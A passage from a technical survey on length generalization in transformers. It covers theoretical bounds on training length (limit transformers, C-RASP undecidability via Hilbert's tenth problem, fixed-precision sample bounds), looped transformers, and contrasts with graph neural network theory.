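Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, were the first to bound the required training length for limit transformers. They prove that if two one-layer limit transformers agree to within ε on all inputs of up to N tokens, they agree to within a constant multiple of ε on inputs of every length. The required N is at most of the order of the larger of these two numbers:

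2^(p/γ) and L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position pattern, |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary, and τ is the distance over which relative position matters. Halving the allowed error multiplies the second number by 4, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64.

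The argument closely resembles Wittig and colleagues' use of covers for GNNs. Attention computes averages, so a long string can have nearly the same effect as a short one with the same proportions of each token. If two transformers agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, test error levelled off as test inputs grew longer, and did so at a lower value when the training inputs had been longer.

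No such bound exists for C-RASP in general. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) showed in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that a computable bound exists only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They also found bounds for some restricted C-RASP programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for two-layer programs from their size.

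Their proof turns equations into strings. For example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes a string with two x's, three y's and six z's, and counting rules force the z's into three blocks of two. For any given polynomial equation, a C-RASP program can accept exactly the strings that encode a whole-number solution. To tell this program from one that rejects everything, a learner has to see a string that encodes a solution. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient training length, checking all strings up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. Matiyasevich's work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial equation.

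The result doesn't contradict Izzo and colleagues' bound for two layers, because the transformers they study cannot react abruptly to small changes in a count. Yang and colleagues also prove that a bound exists if the transformer rounds all its numbers, including those inside attention, to a fixed precision. The training length is then exponential in the size of the transformer, and some tasks need strings that long. With 16 bits, for instance, a transformer can recognize strings with at least 65,536 a's, but the answer is "no" for every training string shorter than that.

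Yang and colleagues suggest that such requirements help explain why transformers in experiments generalize only up to a point. This is plausible for some tasks, but their results concern the worst case. They note that strings of length quadratic in the program's largest constant are enough for the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. Failures on such simple tasks probably come from training.

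The number of examples matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds both together for fixed-precision transformers without position vectors. It compares the learned transformer with the correct one by tracking both as they read a string. Their combined state never returns to one it has left, so it can change only a limited number of times, C. If the two transformers disagree on any string, they must therefore disagree on one of at most C tokens.

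A random string of C tokens is very unlikely to pass through all these changes, however, so longer strings are more informative. For N random training strings of up to K tokens, the error at any greater length is, with high probability, at most

constant × B / ( N × a(K) )

where B depends on the sizes of the two transformers, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a chance of 1 in the size of the vocabulary. With two symbols and C = 10, a(10) is about 0.001 and a(20) is about 0.59. Doubling the length cuts the number of examples that the bound requires by a factor of about 600.

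One of their tasks, detecting whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, shows why. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a string of 50 does so about 60% of the time. In experiments with ordinary training, longer strings reduced the number of examples needed on this task and two others. The bound is too loose to apply to real models because its constants depend on how many different numbers the transformer can represent.

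### Building in the missing loop

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly, much as a GNN can reuse one module in every round. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) applies them to tasks that a RASP-L program can solve by repeating the same steps a number of times that depends on the input. For parity, each pass shifts the input by one place and combines the arriving bit with the running answer. For copying, each pass also shifts by one place, so the task no longer requires arithmetic on positions.

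The training data contained only inputs, final answers and the number of passes. If a five-bit string gets five passes and a six-bit string gets six, the same block has to produce the right answer in both cases. This favours a step that works however many times it is repeated. The block also receives the original input at each pass, and the network has no position vectors.

Fan and colleagues trained their models on problems of length up to about 20. The looped transformer was nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits, and on addition and copying at lengths 10 above the training maximum. Ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as the looped block did worse, and so did versions that looped a fixed number of times. Reusing weights was therefore not enough, because the number of passes also had to match the problem's length.

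The designer has to supply the number of passes for every training example, which requires knowing roughly how the algorithm works. After training, the network can instead run for many passes and use the output from the pass where it is most confident. This worked well when Fan and colleagues chose one stopping point for all test inputs of the same length. Choosing it separately for each input worked less well on tasks such as parity, where the output doesn't settle after the correct pass.

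Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained Fan and colleagues' design to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another, with inputs of up to 12 tokens. On inputs of 15 tokens, they could read the correct intermediate entity from the network's state after each pass. When they replaced this state with one from a different example, the network applied its next relation to the new entity. This is direct evidence that the network reuses a step-by-step procedure on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

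The procedure still broke down on much longer chains. The signals that mark which relation comes next became less reliable, and the network rarely corrected its mistakes, so errors built up as they do in repeated passes of a GNN. Even correct answers on long inputs did not always come from the full procedure. In another task, each step multiplies the current number by an input, adds 1 and takes the remainder. An input of 0 resets the result to 1, so a network could skip every step before it and still be right.

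### Differences from the theory for graph neural networks

Both theories concern whether a task has a simple solution built from operations the architecture already performs, but they define simplicity differently. Linear algorithmic alignment requires the modules to learn linear functions, because distances and other values can exceed the training range. RASP-L allows any function of an 8-bit value, including nonlinear ones, because those values stay within a fixed range. Its restrictions apply to positions and counts, which grow with input length.

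With C-RASP, researchers can also prove that a task has no simple solution. Under the original definition of alignment, a failure might only mean that nobody has found the right algorithm. The communication argument rules out every limit transformer, so researchers can use the theory to predict failures before training a network.

The theory has stronger results about training for GNNs than for transformers. Xu and colleagues' theorem on the maximum degree covers training by gradient descent, though only for a simplified network of infinite width. For transformers, Huang and colleagues instead study a learner that searches for a nearly simplest transformer that fits every short input, and one of the learners that Henry and colleagues study draws random weights until they fit the data. Under Nerem and colleagues' theorem, the training loss can certify that a GNN computes shortest paths on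 graphs of any size. Yang and colleagues' result rules out a general certificate of this kind for transformers that do not round inside attention, because no algorithm can determine when the training strings are long enough.
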